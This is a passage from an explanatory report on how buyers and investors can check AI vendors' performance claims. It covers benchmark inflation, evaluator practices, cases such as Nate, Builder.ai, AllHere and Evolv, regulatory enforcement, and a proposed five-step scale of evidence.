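The rank is good evidence against the claim of "one of the highest accuracy rates". It doesn't show that the software was bad, because the leading algorithms differ by tiny margins and a doorbell may not need the most accurate one. The bias claim is harder to judge, since people disagree about what counts as unbiased. Ferguson wrote in a concurring statement that "bias" has several reasonable meanings. IntelliVision had not chosen one, so in his view it needed evidence for all of them.

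NIST's test could not check IntelliVision's claim that it had trained its software on millions of faces, which only the company's records could confirm or refute. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and created altered copies to make up the rest. The version a developer submits may also differ from the one it sells, and the visa photographs used in testing are much clearer than pictures from a front porch. IntelliVision settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC's order requires it to have competent and reliable testing behind any future claim about accuracy or bias.

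### Evaluators open to small firms

Most AI products have no equivalent of the NIST test, but some evaluators do test small firms' systems. ARC Prize tests them on hidden puzzles and publishes the findings even when they are unflattering, as it did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It acknowledges one weakness in this arrangement, which is that when a model runs on a vendor's computers, the puzzles pass through those computers. It therefore calls that set "semi-private" and keeps another set for contest entries that run without an internet connection.

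A vendor may also give the tester a better model than customers get, as people suspected with Reflection 70B. Artificial Analysis founders George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith said on the *Latent Space* podcast in January 2026 that they guard against this by opening accounts under other names and testing models as ordinary customers. They also said that nobody pays for a place on the public rankings, but the firm does sell private benchmarking to AI companies.

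Evaluation Cards collects products' published scores in one place but doesn't run tests. It records who reported each score, how much of the test set-up they disclosed, and whether two scores on the same benchmark are comparable. Its guide for journalists recommends first checking whether a figure comes from the developer or from someone else. In its example, 14 of the 39 details in a model's record are filled in (36 percent).

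The guide also warns that a blank means nobody reported a score and should not count as a failure. Savant's product page, for example, lists 92.6 percent for Savant at 4 million tokens and "Not reported" for four rivals. Most models on the market accept only about 1 million tokens and could not take the test. The page therefore shows that Savant leads in how much it can read, but not how its accuracy at that length compares with its rivals'.

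### How a public score gets inflated

An accurate score can still give a false picture of the product, usually because of choices made before or around the test.

The first way to inflate a test score is to train on the test questions or on very similar material. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They trained one model on varying amounts of the site's data and scored it on a benchmark built from similar questions. The model won 23.5 percent of its comparisons when trained on none of the site's data, and 49.9 percent when that data made up 70 percent of its training material. Its score on a general knowledge benchmark did not improve, so it had mostly learned what the site's visitors ask and like.

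Subquadratic had a similar experience with the retrieval benchmark MRCR. Ramirez and colleagues admit that versions of their model with the highest MRCR scores often felt worse to use, and that raising the score sometimes harmed the work they cared about, such as analysing contracts. They came to rely more on another benchmark. This admission is useful to buyers because Dangel's launch post had presented MRCR as a closer proxy for real-world use.

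Another way is to run the test many times and publish the best result. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model that each answer 70 percent of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, the best of the ten will score about 77 on average, by chance alone. The company can honestly report 77, but customers won't get that performance in use. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, and the site's operators disputed some of their conclusions, but the site did allow private testing of several versions.

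The last way is to choose weak rivals. Dangel's launch post compared SubQ with Claude Opus, Anthropic's leading model, but not always with the same version.

| Benchmark | SubQ | Version in the launch post | Version left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81.8 | Opus 4.6: 80.8 | Opus 4.7: 87.6 |
| MRCR v2 (finding several facts) | 65.9 | Opus 4.7: 32.2 | Opus 4.6: 76 |

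Cuth's review gives the missing score for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic published the one for Opus 4.6 when it launched that model. In each row, SubQ beats the Claude version shown but loses to the one left out. The post did include a stronger rival on MRCR, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 74. Test settings may also differ slightly between companies. A reader can catch this trick without technical knowledge by checking that a rival has the same version number throughout the table.

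### A claim that came with its own check

Some claims don't need a trusted tester. In early November 2026, a startup named Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The theorem implies that, when answering yes-or-no questions about a large body of data, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public model from Anthropic.

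This was a far bolder claim than 98 percent accuracy, and it came from a little-known company. But the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument against fixed rules of logic. Anyone can download Lean for free and run the check. The result doesn't depend on who paid for the proof or whether its makers are honest.

People still have to confirm one thing, that the statement in the file is the conjecture, because a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

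The certificate settles whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't show how often the startup's system succeeds, how many other problems it failed on, or how much the staff helped. The proof is one very impressive demonstration of the system, and an investor still needs answers to these questions, as with any demonstration.

A proof checker could verify few claims about AI products. No proof can show that a detector judges essays correctly or that a summary tool is safe in a hospital. Part of Subquadratic's claim comes closer than most to being provable, because the operations in an attention step can be counted. If the company published its selection code, anyone with suitable hardware could run it on 12 million tokens and count them. Publishing the code would give away the method its business depends on, so for now the figure of almost 1,000 rests on the company's word.

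## Where did existing checks fail, and who caught the claims?

Before a fund invests, it examines the company's accounts, product and prospects, a process called due diligence. A school district compares bids and asks for references. In several well-documented cases, these checks did not stop a doubtful claim about an AI product, and someone else raised the alarm.

### Nate and the investor's question

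Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to make online shopping quicker. Someone who found sneakers on any shop's website could buy them with one tap, and the app would supposedly choose the size, fill in the address and card details, and confirm the order. Competitors used bots, simple programs that work only on the websites they were built for. Saniger told investors that Nate's AI could handle any shop.

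In April 2025 the SEC sued Saniger, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the SEC's complaint, he raised more than $42 million. *The First Real Test*, an overview of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that he has pleaded not guilty. The account that follows is therefore the government's.

In February 2020, an employee of a venture fund asked Saniger for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved." This was nearly the ideal question, and close to the one Presto's investors should have asked. Saniger replied that, looking only at "the automation piece", success was 93 to 97 percent, and above 99 percent on the sites most important to Nate's customers. At the time, contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand. The fund invested $4 million five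 weeks later.

The employee had asked about human involvement, but Saniger replied with a rate of "success". An order that a worker typed in correctly also counts as a success.

The same employee also tried the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete their orders promptly. He had told another fund that an average order took 10 seconds, far less than a person would need. An investor could have tested that figure by timing an order from a friend's account, since the friend's address would not have been on the list.

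Better evidence existed inside the company. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes a dashboard that displayed the automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees that the data were a trade secret. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold an automation rate or a test score. The company also had to pay hundreds of call-centre workers, so an investor who reviewed its payments would probably have discovered the workers.

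Nate raised another $34 million in a round that closed in June 2021. That month an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero", and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors. The first fund put in a further $5.4 million. By Goldman's reasoning, the fund's confidence added little evidence beyond Saniger's own claims, because the fund had learned about the technology from him, though new investors may have taken it as a second opinion.

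In June 2022 The Information, a technology news site, published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. It came a year too late for existing investors, who lost nearly everything, but it protected potential investors in the next round, which Nate could not complete. The company closed in January 2023, and charges followed more than two years later. The SEC concedes that Nate had some real automation by the time the article appeared, because in the autumn of 2021 it began using the kind of bots that Saniger had disparaged to investors.

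Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case over AI disclosures to head towards a trial instead of a settlement. If it gets there, a jury will hear both sides of an AI-washing claim.

### Builder.ai's early warning

Investors in Builder.ai were warned much sooner. The London company began in 2016 as Engineer.ai and offered to help small businesses build apps with AI. In August 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did most of the work and that the company had exaggerated its AI. The report drew on documents and interviews with current and former staff. A former executive had made a similar accusation in a lawsuit that year.

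The company had raised about $30 million by then. It changed its name and kept raising money, reaching a total of $450 million from backers that included Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to a news summary in *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. At its peak, investors valued it at $1.5 billion.

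It may have been reasonable for the later investors to discount the 2019 story, because the product did change. But the story was also evidence of how carefully the company described itself, so they should have verified its other figures. Nisli (2026), a law student writing on venture capital, describes the AI label as "a pricing mechanism" in which a startup's valuation rises the more it exaggerates. An investor who expects others to pay that higher price has less reason to check the startup's claims.

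Overstated sales figures brought Builder.ai down. The company gave its auditor accounts that cut its 2024 revenue estimate from $220 million to about $55 million and its 2023 sales from $180 million to about $45 million, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, an article in the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. Viola Credit, which had lent the company $50 million, then took $37 million from its bank accounts, as International Business Times UK's *Builder.ai Collapses* reports, and Builder.ai could no longer pay its staff. It entered insolvency in 2025. The company's own explanation, quoted by eWeek, was that it had "been unable to recover from historic challenges and past decisions".

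### The story of the 700 engineers

When Builder.ai collapsed, many outlets reported that its assistant, Natasha, had been 700 engineers in India pretending to be software. The story was probably easier to believe because it seemed to fit what the Journal had reported six years earlier.

The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. A finance writer repeated it to more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and news sites quoted the writer. The Pragmatic Engineer also repeated it before its author interviewed former employees and published a correction.

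According to those employees, about 15 engineers had built a working code generator that ran on OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Builder.ai also used between 500 and 1,000 outsourced developers to write apps for its customers, and the number probably came from this network. The company had not hidden the network. Its 2021 advertising said, in Natasha's voice, that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's idea.

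The former engineers have an interest in defending their work and did not see the company's accounts, so their word does not clear its management. But the viral version was implausible in itself. A person writing code before replying would take 10 to 30 minutes, and a customer would notice. By 2024 a language model could do the job faster and more cheaply than a hidden programmer. A reporter could have asked how the trick would work, or called one former employee.

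The correction has not reached every record. In the OECD entry, the title gives false claims about AI as the cause, while a news summary gives overstated sales. Anyone who uses such a database to count AI-washing cases will include this one, even though the AI worked in the years when investors put in most of their money. The 2019 report and the 2025 rumour concern different products at different times, so the first does not confirm the second.

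### Los Angeles and its chatbot

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district, which has more than 560,000 students, introduced a chatbot named Ed. It was supposed to tell students and parents about grades, attendance and bus schedules, and to help with learning. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before". The district had hired a startup named AllHere to build it for up to $6 million over five years, according to Education Week (2024).

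About three months later AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched Ed off. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September. In November prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. She has pleaded not guilty (Education Week, 2026).

Several separate matters have since run together in accounts of the case.

| Matter | Who raised it | Where it stands |
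|---|---|---|
| The founder lied to investors about the company's finances | Federal prosecutors | Charged in 2024, not guilty plea |
| The company mishandled sensitive student data | A company whistleblower, through The 74, an education news site | Not part of the indictment |
| The chatbot would speed up learning | The superintendent's own promise | No result either way |
| The district chose the vendor improperly | Reporters, and an FBI inquiry | No charges against Carvalho as of June 2026 |

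The indictment concerns what Smith-Griffin told investors about AllHere's revenue and customers. In *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024), the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that she told them in 2021 that AllHere had earned about $3.7 million the year before, when it had earned about $11,000, and that New York City's school system was a customer. An investor could have checked the customer claim with a phone call. Neither claim concerns the quality of the chatbot's answers, and the EdWeek Market Brief (2024) notes that the indictment does not address the privacy questions.

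Nobody has shown whether Ed was a good or bad chatbot, because students had barely used it when Carvalho made his promise. A trial in a few schools, with a comparison group, would have been the normal way to find out. The district was still hoping to salvage Ed when prosecutors charged the founder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024).

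The district also depended on AllHere staying in business for five years, and it paid the company $3 million before the collapse. Forbes had named Smith-Griffin to its 30 Under 30 list, and Time had listed AllHere among the top education technology companies that same year. The district could have learned from a bank statement or audited accounts how many months of salaries the company could pay, which neither honour showed.

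How the district chose AllHere remains in dispute. Carvalho has said he had no role and that AllHere won through the legally required bidding. In 2026, The 74 found an invitation for district leaders to meet AllHere's representatives five months before the contract vote, but could not confirm that the meeting took place, according to LA School Report. Debra Kerr, who called the meeting, was a longtime friend and business associate of Carvalho and says AllHere owes her $630,000 for her work. The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026. He denies wrongdoing and had not been charged as of June, according to Education Week (2026).

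### Weapons scanners at the school door

Evolv Technologies sold schools a scanner that it claimed was much better than a metal detector. It said students could walk through without emptying their bags, and AI would pick out guns, knives and bombs while ignoring keys and laptops. It also claimed fewer false alarms, quicker entry and lower staff costs. By the time of the FTC's case in 2024, more than 800 schools had the scanners.

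A university centre for sports security in Mississippi had tested Evolv's scanner, but the public version of its findings omitted that the scanner had missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs. The BBC and IPVM, a trade publication that examines security equipment, reported on a fuller version of the findings in 2022. Evolv argued that publishing such details would help attackers. That is a fair reason not to make them public, but a school considering a purchase could have received them in confidence.

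With only 24 walk-throughs, the true miss rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 22 to 63 percent. Even the lowest rate would mean missing about one knife in five.

In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a high school in Utica, New York, and stabbed another student. The district had spent nearly $4 million on the system. According to the FTC's complaint, school officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and about half of its alarms were false.

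The school would not have found this weakness through ordinary use. When a scanner flags a laptop, the guard sees the mistake at once, but when it misses a knife, nobody notices unless someone uses the knife. To find the weakness, the school would have had to send a staff member through the scanner with a knife. If the scanner misses 42 percent of large knives, five such tests would have about a 93 percent chance of revealing at least one miss.

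One missed knife disproves a claim to detect all weapons, but it does not show that the scanner is worse than a metal detector, which also misses things. A tester would have to send the same knives and laptops through both to compare them.

Under its settlement with the FTC, Evolv may not make unsupported claims about how well its scanners detect weapons or ignore harmless objects, or about their speed and cost. It also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, including those that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The settlement included no fine, but the right to leave was probably worth more to a school in the middle of a multi-year contract than a share of a fine would have been.

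### What the SEC does about AI claims

The SEC's rules apply to any company that sells shares, including a startup that pitches to only a few funds. A company breaks them if it makes a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would consider important. For some charges, the SEC only has to prove carelessness.

No SEC rule specifically covers AI. SEC staff said in June 2024 that existing requirements could cover it and that companies should have a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. An advisory committee proposed in December 2025 that companies define what they mean by AI, but EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that neither the staff statement nor the proposal is binding. SEC chair Paul Atkins has argued for relying on materiality rather than detailed mandates, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Touts Open-Minded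 Approach to AI*.

David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director since May 2026, told Reuters on 30 October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. He warned that where companies fail to disclose accurately, "enforcement will be present" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He named no company. Investors feared an AI bubble and circular deals at the time, so he may be focusing on businesses much larger than Nate.

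The agency also has fewer people to carry out the warning, having lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that its enforcement actions of all kinds fell 40 percent, from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 456 and then 348. The SEC's leaders reject case counts as a measure of success, and according to the law firm McGuireWoods, they gave AI washing by a private startup as an example of the cases they want.

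On 26 August 2026 the SEC filed settled charges against GenesisAI, a very small Miami startup that had promoted an online marketplace for AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, an average of roughly $1,300 each, through offerings open to the general public. It forecast revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, valued itself at more than $200 million, and advertised as many as 25 "partnerships" and a waiting list of customers. The SEC alleged that the marketplace was never commercially viable, that the valuations were the founder's own estimates, and that no waiting list existed.

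The founder, Archil Cheishvili, agreed to pay about $109,000, or 2 percent of the money raised, without admitting the allegations. GenesisAI had already stopped developing its product in January 2025, according to Investment Executive's *AI startup misled investors*, so the case came too late to warn investors. An investor who had contacted a few of the 25 partners in 2020 might have learned more than the public learned from the SEC's release six years later.

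Most of the SEC's AI cases have been about whether the AI existed or whether the business figures were true. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over claims about their use of AI that the SEC found false or misleading. The same year the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a hiring startup. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that was when the SEC's scrutiny reached private companies.

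The Kubient case comes closest to a dispute over performance. Kubient advertised software that prevented about 300 percent more advertising fraud than rival products, and the SEC alleged that it had no data behind the claim. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day. Even in that case, the issue was whether a test had taken place. A startup that ran a real but badly chosen test, like the one behind Workado's figure, has much less to fear from the SEC than from the FTC.

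### Eight claims and who caught them

The dates in the last column show when the claim was current, when someone publicly challenged it, and when a regulator or prosecutor acted.

| Company | Claim | What people relied on | Who caught it | Claim, exposure, enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | 93 to 97 percent "success" through automation | The founder's answer and a trial purchase | Reporters at The Information | February 2020, June 2022, April 2025 |
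| Builder.ai | AI does much of the work of building an app | The company's own account | Staff, through The Wall Street Journal | 2018, August 2019, none before the 2025 insolvency |
| AllHere | Revenue of $3.7 million | The founder's figures | Prosecutors, in public, after the collapse | 2021, 2024, November 2024 |
| Evolv | Scanners find weapons and ignore harmless objects | Marketing and an incomplete test report | IPVM and the BBC | By 2021, 2022, November 2024 |
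| Presto | No human order taking | Company filings and working restaurants | SEC investigators | 2022, 2023, January 2025 |
| DoNotPay | A robot lawyer that can replace a human one | Interviews and a miscredited quotation | Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal | By 2021, January 2023, September 2024 |
| Workado | 98 percent accuracy | A students' test on other material | The FTC | October 2023, April 2025, April 2025 |
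| Cox Media | Advertisements based on overheard conversations | Sales pages and a pitch deck | 404 Media found the claim, the FTC alleged it was false | 2023, December 2023, May 2026 |

Enforcement came 20 months after doubts about DoNotPay became public, about two years after for Evolv and almost three years after for Nate. In the meantime, a buyer who searched only for official actions would have missed those doubts, but a search for the vendor's name with "lawsuit", "former employee" or "test" might have turned up the article on Nate, the report on Evolv or Tewson's letter.

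Few of the people who caught these claims studied the AI itself. Tewson knew what a demand letter should contain. The reporters on Engineer.ai talked to people who worked there, and those on Evolv obtained a document the company had not advertised. The FTC and the SEC could demand files. All of these people and agencies had a source of information the vendor had not prepared for them, such as an employee, an internal record or a task whose right answer they already knew. By contrast, Nate's investors had a pitch deck, a founder's email and a demonstration, all from Nate.

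They also lost nothing if the claim turned out to be false, and reporters gain from finding that out. An investor who has already put in $4 million loses, and so does a superintendent who has promised unprecedented learning in front of cameras. That doesn't make either of them dishonest, but it is a reason for someone who doesn't need the deal to go ahead to check the claim before anyone invests or makes a public promise.

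### The cases that nobody caught

The table cannot show how common false claims are, because the eight companies in it were included only after somebody looked, found a problem and made it public. Many other vendors have never been investigated. Investigations also don't always settle the matter. For example, the dispute over Pieces' error rate ended without anyone publishing a corrected one.

Some deceptions are also easier to catch. Nate allegedly needed hundreds of workers to place its orders, any of whom could have told a reporter. Only a few employees may know which test produced an accuracy figure, and they might sincerely believe the figure even if the test was badly chosen. Exposed cases therefore probably overrepresent hidden workers and underrepresent statistical errors. Workado's error came to light partly because the students had published their results. Outsiders would have had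 little to find if the company had run the same poor test in private.

For the same reason, a feature that the exposed companies share is not necessarily a warning sign. Builder.ai and AllHere both had famous investors and awards, but so do plenty of honest startups. Testing whether awards predict deception would require knowing how often they go to vendors whose claims hold up, and nobody has assembled that comparison group. Without it, the cases are more useful for learning which checks can work than for deciding which vendors to suspect.

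## What evidence should a non-expert ask for?

The exposed cases show which questions can uncover a weak claim, but a buyer or investor also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Experts have not agreed on this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent testing practices as "only beginning to emerge". *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that standards for competent and reliable evidence about AI performance are still developing.

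The standard below is therefore a proposal that no regulator has adopted. The user writes out the full claim, grades the evidence on a five-step scale, and compares the grade with what is at stake if the claim is false.

### Write the claim in one sentence

The sentence should contain all six parts of a capability claim: task, material, conditions, comparator, measure and number. For the software that reads invoices, it might be:

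> Version 3.2, working without human help, got the supplier, date and total all correct on 388 of 400 scanned invoices from small building firms, compared with 360 for the program it replaces.

The user sends this sentence to the vendor and asks for a written confirmation or correction. A vendor that strikes out "without human help" is admitting that people do some of the work, which Nate's investor needed to know. A vendor that can't fill in the number probably hasn't run a test. Narrowing the sentence, perhaps to typed invoices only, is a good sign, because it shows that the vendor knows where its product stops working.

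### Five steps of evidence

| Step | What supports the claim | What to request | Answers that should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion | The vendor's word, including demonstrations, customer logos and news stories that repeat it | The one-sentence claim, dated and confirmed in writing | "Up to 99 percent", or a refusal to write it down |
| 2. Vendor's own test | A test that the vendor ran and reports in full | What the test items were, where they came from, how many there were, each kind of error, the date and the product version | One overall figure, or "details available on request" |
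| 3. Commissioned test | A test by an outsider whom the vendor paid, with tasks or a report that the vendor could influence | The whole report, the contract terms on tasks and publication, and a list of other tests the vendor has paid for | A summary or badge alone, or "we can't discuss other tests" |
| 4. Independent test | A test on held-out data by someone free to publish any result | The report from the tester's own website, with its funding and the version tested | "We withdrew", or a result for an older product |
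| 5. Open check | Public access, a public test or a machine-checked proof, so that anyone can repeat the check | Access on ordinary customer terms, and the test files | Terms that ban publishing results, or special access for reviewers |

Each step describes the evidence for a single claim, not the quality of the company, and a claim on the lowest step may still be true. Subquadratic's claims fell on different steps because Appen had measured the saving in computation at 1 million tokens but not at 12 million.

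"In full" can't mean every technical detail, because almost nobody reports those. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 50,000 published combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports left out all of the basic settings. A small vendor that omits these settings is doing what the largest companies do. Omitting the number of test items or the kinds of error is much harder to excuse, because the vendor must have counted both to get its figure.

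The user should get these documents before signing anything, because a vendor may not keep a promise to share them later. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for research that uses machine learning, cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request. The researchers who asked did not get the data for 93 percent of the papers.

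When a vendor has commissioned a test, the list of other tests it commissioned matters as much as the report, because a vendor that can hide its failures will eventually have a pass to advertise. A few vendors will say they commissioned only one test, and it is worth getting that in writing.

Two tests of legal software show why an independent tester needs the right to publish. In early 2025 Vals AI, a benchmarking company, compared four legal AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks. It had also evaluated a fifth tool, Lexis+AI, but the maker withdrew it from the published sections (Vals AI's *Industry Reports*). That October Vals AI put 200 questions on US law to three specialised products and ChatGPT (Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*). The vendor vLex had agreed to take part but pulled out before publication, so the published results do not cover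 its product. Its spokesperson said the test was not designed for enterprise tools (Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025)). That may well be the real reason, but a lawyer choosing software cannot tell whether the vendor withdrew because of a bad score.

Anyone can now buy access to Subquadratic's Savant, but public access provides the strongest kind of evidence only if somebody has used it to test the product. Even then, twenty trials by one customer may be weaker evidence than a vendor's careful test on 5,000 cases. Public access is still valuable, because a vendor that offers it knows that anybody could expose a false figure.

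### How much evidence the stakes require

| If the claim is false | Example | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer loses a small sum and sees the mistakes | An app that identifies garden birds | Assertion, plus the buyer's own trial |
| The buyer loses a year's fees and some weeks of work | Invoice software for a small firm | Vendor's own test, plus 20 of the buyer's own cases |
| The buyer or investor loses a large sum for good | A multi-year contract, or an investment of millions | Commissioned test, with its contract terms |
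| Other people lose money, a job or their good name | A text detector that a school uses in discipline | Independent test |
| Other people may be injured or die | A weapons scanner, or software that reads brain scans | Independent test in a similar setting, plus checks after purchase |
| The public believes something untrue | A news story that states a breakthrough as fact | Independent test or open check |

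These lines are a matter of judgement, and a cautious buyer could reasonably move every row up a step. The table includes harm to people who never chose the product. For example, a bad detector costs a school its subscription fee, but it can also lead to a wrongly accused student losing a degree.

How much evidence to ask for depends partly on how easily the user can get out of the contract. A monthly contract with a refund clause justifies accepting less evidence than a five-year contract paid in advance.

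How much evidence to ask for also depends on whether mistakes come to light. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies that use predictions commercially can often see quickly whether they came true, and that this feedback is a better test than any checklist. A shop that buys software to forecast tomorrow's sales will know within weeks whether it works. Where mistakes stay hidden, as with a school's text detector or weapons scanner, the user should ask for one further step of evidence.

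Young companies often have no commissioned or independent test to offer. An investor or large buyer can then pay for one and make the deal conditional on the result. If the investor or buyer picks the tester and the tasks, and the vendor hasn't seen the test data, the test is close to independent, though the public may not be able to read it.

### Where existing guides stop

Technical guides already describe much of this evidence, but experts wrote most of them for other experts. *REFORMS* lists 32 items in eight modules, which 19 researchers agreed on for scientific studies. The researchers deliberately left out "predictive analytics", the commercial use of predictions, which many vendors sell.

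A layperson can still use several items on the checklist, such as how many samples the study had, which population the claim is about, and where the authors expect their findings not to hold. Other items need an expert. Some of these cover data leakage, where information from the test slips into training, for instance because scans of the same patient appear in both. Others cover whether the comparisons use appropriate baselines and whether the data meet the assumptions of a statistical test. A layperson can see whether the vendor has answered these items but not whether the answers are right.

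*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reports on whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. It covers how developers report their tests and, by its own account, does not judge the tests themselves. Several items carry over easily to sales claims: the exact model version, the number of test items, an example question with the model's response, and the result that would have disproved the conclusion. For the last item, a buyer can ask, "What score would have made you drop this claim?"

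Laypeople can't judge whether the graders agreed with one another often enough, or whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability. Results showing full ability are useful when testing for danger, but they would mislead a buyer, who needs to know how the model usually performs for ordinary users.

Guidance for testers also tends to leave out what laypeople find difficult, which is interpreting the results. A best-practice document on automated tests from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes interpretation from its scope.

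The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) is much easier to use. It gives businesses 46 questions in plain language, five of them on testing and performance, and for each topic it lists what a good answer contains and what to get in writing. For testing and performance, it tells buyers to look for "Evidence of testing, not just assurances", which is the difference between the first two steps above. But it doesn't explain how to tell a good test from a bad one, how many cases a test needs, or who should run it. Buyers must also decide whether the training data are relevant to their industry and whether the security suits the data, and many would need an expert for both.

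Some of the guide's other questions would have been useful in past cases. Asking who built the AI model could have exposed Workado's borrowed model and Presto's use of Hi Auto. Checking for openness about subcontractors, as the guide advises, might have revealed Presto's order-takers. The guide also covers data ownership, incidents and leaving the contract, which the five steps omit, so a buyer would do well to use both.

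### Three past claims

- **Workado:** The standard would have stopped a careful buyer, because a full report of the test would have listed research abstracts while the written claim covered marketing copy.
- **DoNotPay:** It would have stopped anyone who asked for a test, because the company had not tested its legal features against a human lawyer.
- **Subquadratic in May 2026:** It would have told buyers to wait but would not have called the claim false.

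A DoNotPay subscriber with a parking ticket, however, had $36 at stake and would probably not have asked for test reports. Under the table above, a trial would have been enough for that subscriber to go ahead. The standard would have been more useful to reporters and to customers with a divorce or a lawsuit.

The verdict on Subquadratic depends on how people use the scale. According to Codersera's *SubQ Explained* (2026), the main efficiency figures at launch came from single runs by the company, and the model was available only in a private beta. That put the company on the second step at best, and its figure for 12 million tokens was close to an assertion. Six days later, Appen's first results moved part of the claim up to a commissioned test. Most customers lost little by waiting, since in June the company was still deploying its next model only with selected partners. Investors had more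 to lose, because anyone who insisted on a published outside test could have missed the company's $29 million first funding round. They could have asked to test the model privately instead.

These results are weak support for the standard, because its steps were built from these same cases, with the outcomes already known. A fairer test would be to grade a few dozen current claims, publish the grades, and check in two or three years which claims held up. The favourable verdicts also assume that somebody asked the vendor and that the vendor answered honestly.

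### Can small firms afford the tests?

A specialised outside test may cost more than a small vendor earns from a customer, and the vendor may need customers before it can afford the test. Large companies can afford many such tests. Requiring outside tests could therefore let large companies dominate the market without making claims more accurate.

For much software, though, running the test is cheap. ARC Prize spent under $150 on its hidden puzzles. The expensive part is usually the set of cases with known answers, which buyers often already have in their files. The law firm Reed Smith advises organisations to run pilots with several suppliers on real data, which moves part of the cost to the buyer, the side with more money. Testing can also help small vendors. In Vals AI's October results, which did not include the three largest legal research companies, the best performer was Counsel Stack,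 one of the smaller vendors that took part.

Public programmes may eventually help. NIST's *FAQs* describe a programme, due to start in summer 2026, in which the agency scores developers' models on data they have not seen and publishes the results. Anyone who accepts the rules may submit a model, and organisations can contribute test data. But the first phase takes very few models and covers only quantum dots, genomics and video events, so it cannot yet help a company that sells invoice software, for example.

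None of this helps much when the claim concerns rare, serious errors, as with Pieces' severe hallucinations. The vendor can advertise a weaker claim instead. A clinician could check 3,000 summaries in about six weeks, and finding no severe errors would support a rate below 1 in 1,000. That limit is a hundred times higher than the rate Pieces advertised, but a hospital could verify it.

### When the vendor has something to hide for good reason

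A vendor with an excellent product could have good reasons to refuse half the requests in the table. A startup's method may be its only valuable asset. Hospitals can't hand out patient records, a published test set soon stops being held-out data, and a list of the knives that a scanner misses would help someone carry one into a school.

Most of these requests, however, are for results, not methods. For details that really are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent third party, and publish that party's statement. They were writing about dangerous biological information, but the arrangement would suit trade secrets too. NIST also promises to protect the models that developers submit to its programme.

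This arrangement leaves the reader to judge the third party, and it can't replace evidence that nobody has. Secrecy can explain why a claim, such as Subquadratic's figure for 12 million tokens, sits on a low step, but it is no reason to move the claim up.

### Vendors will learn the answers

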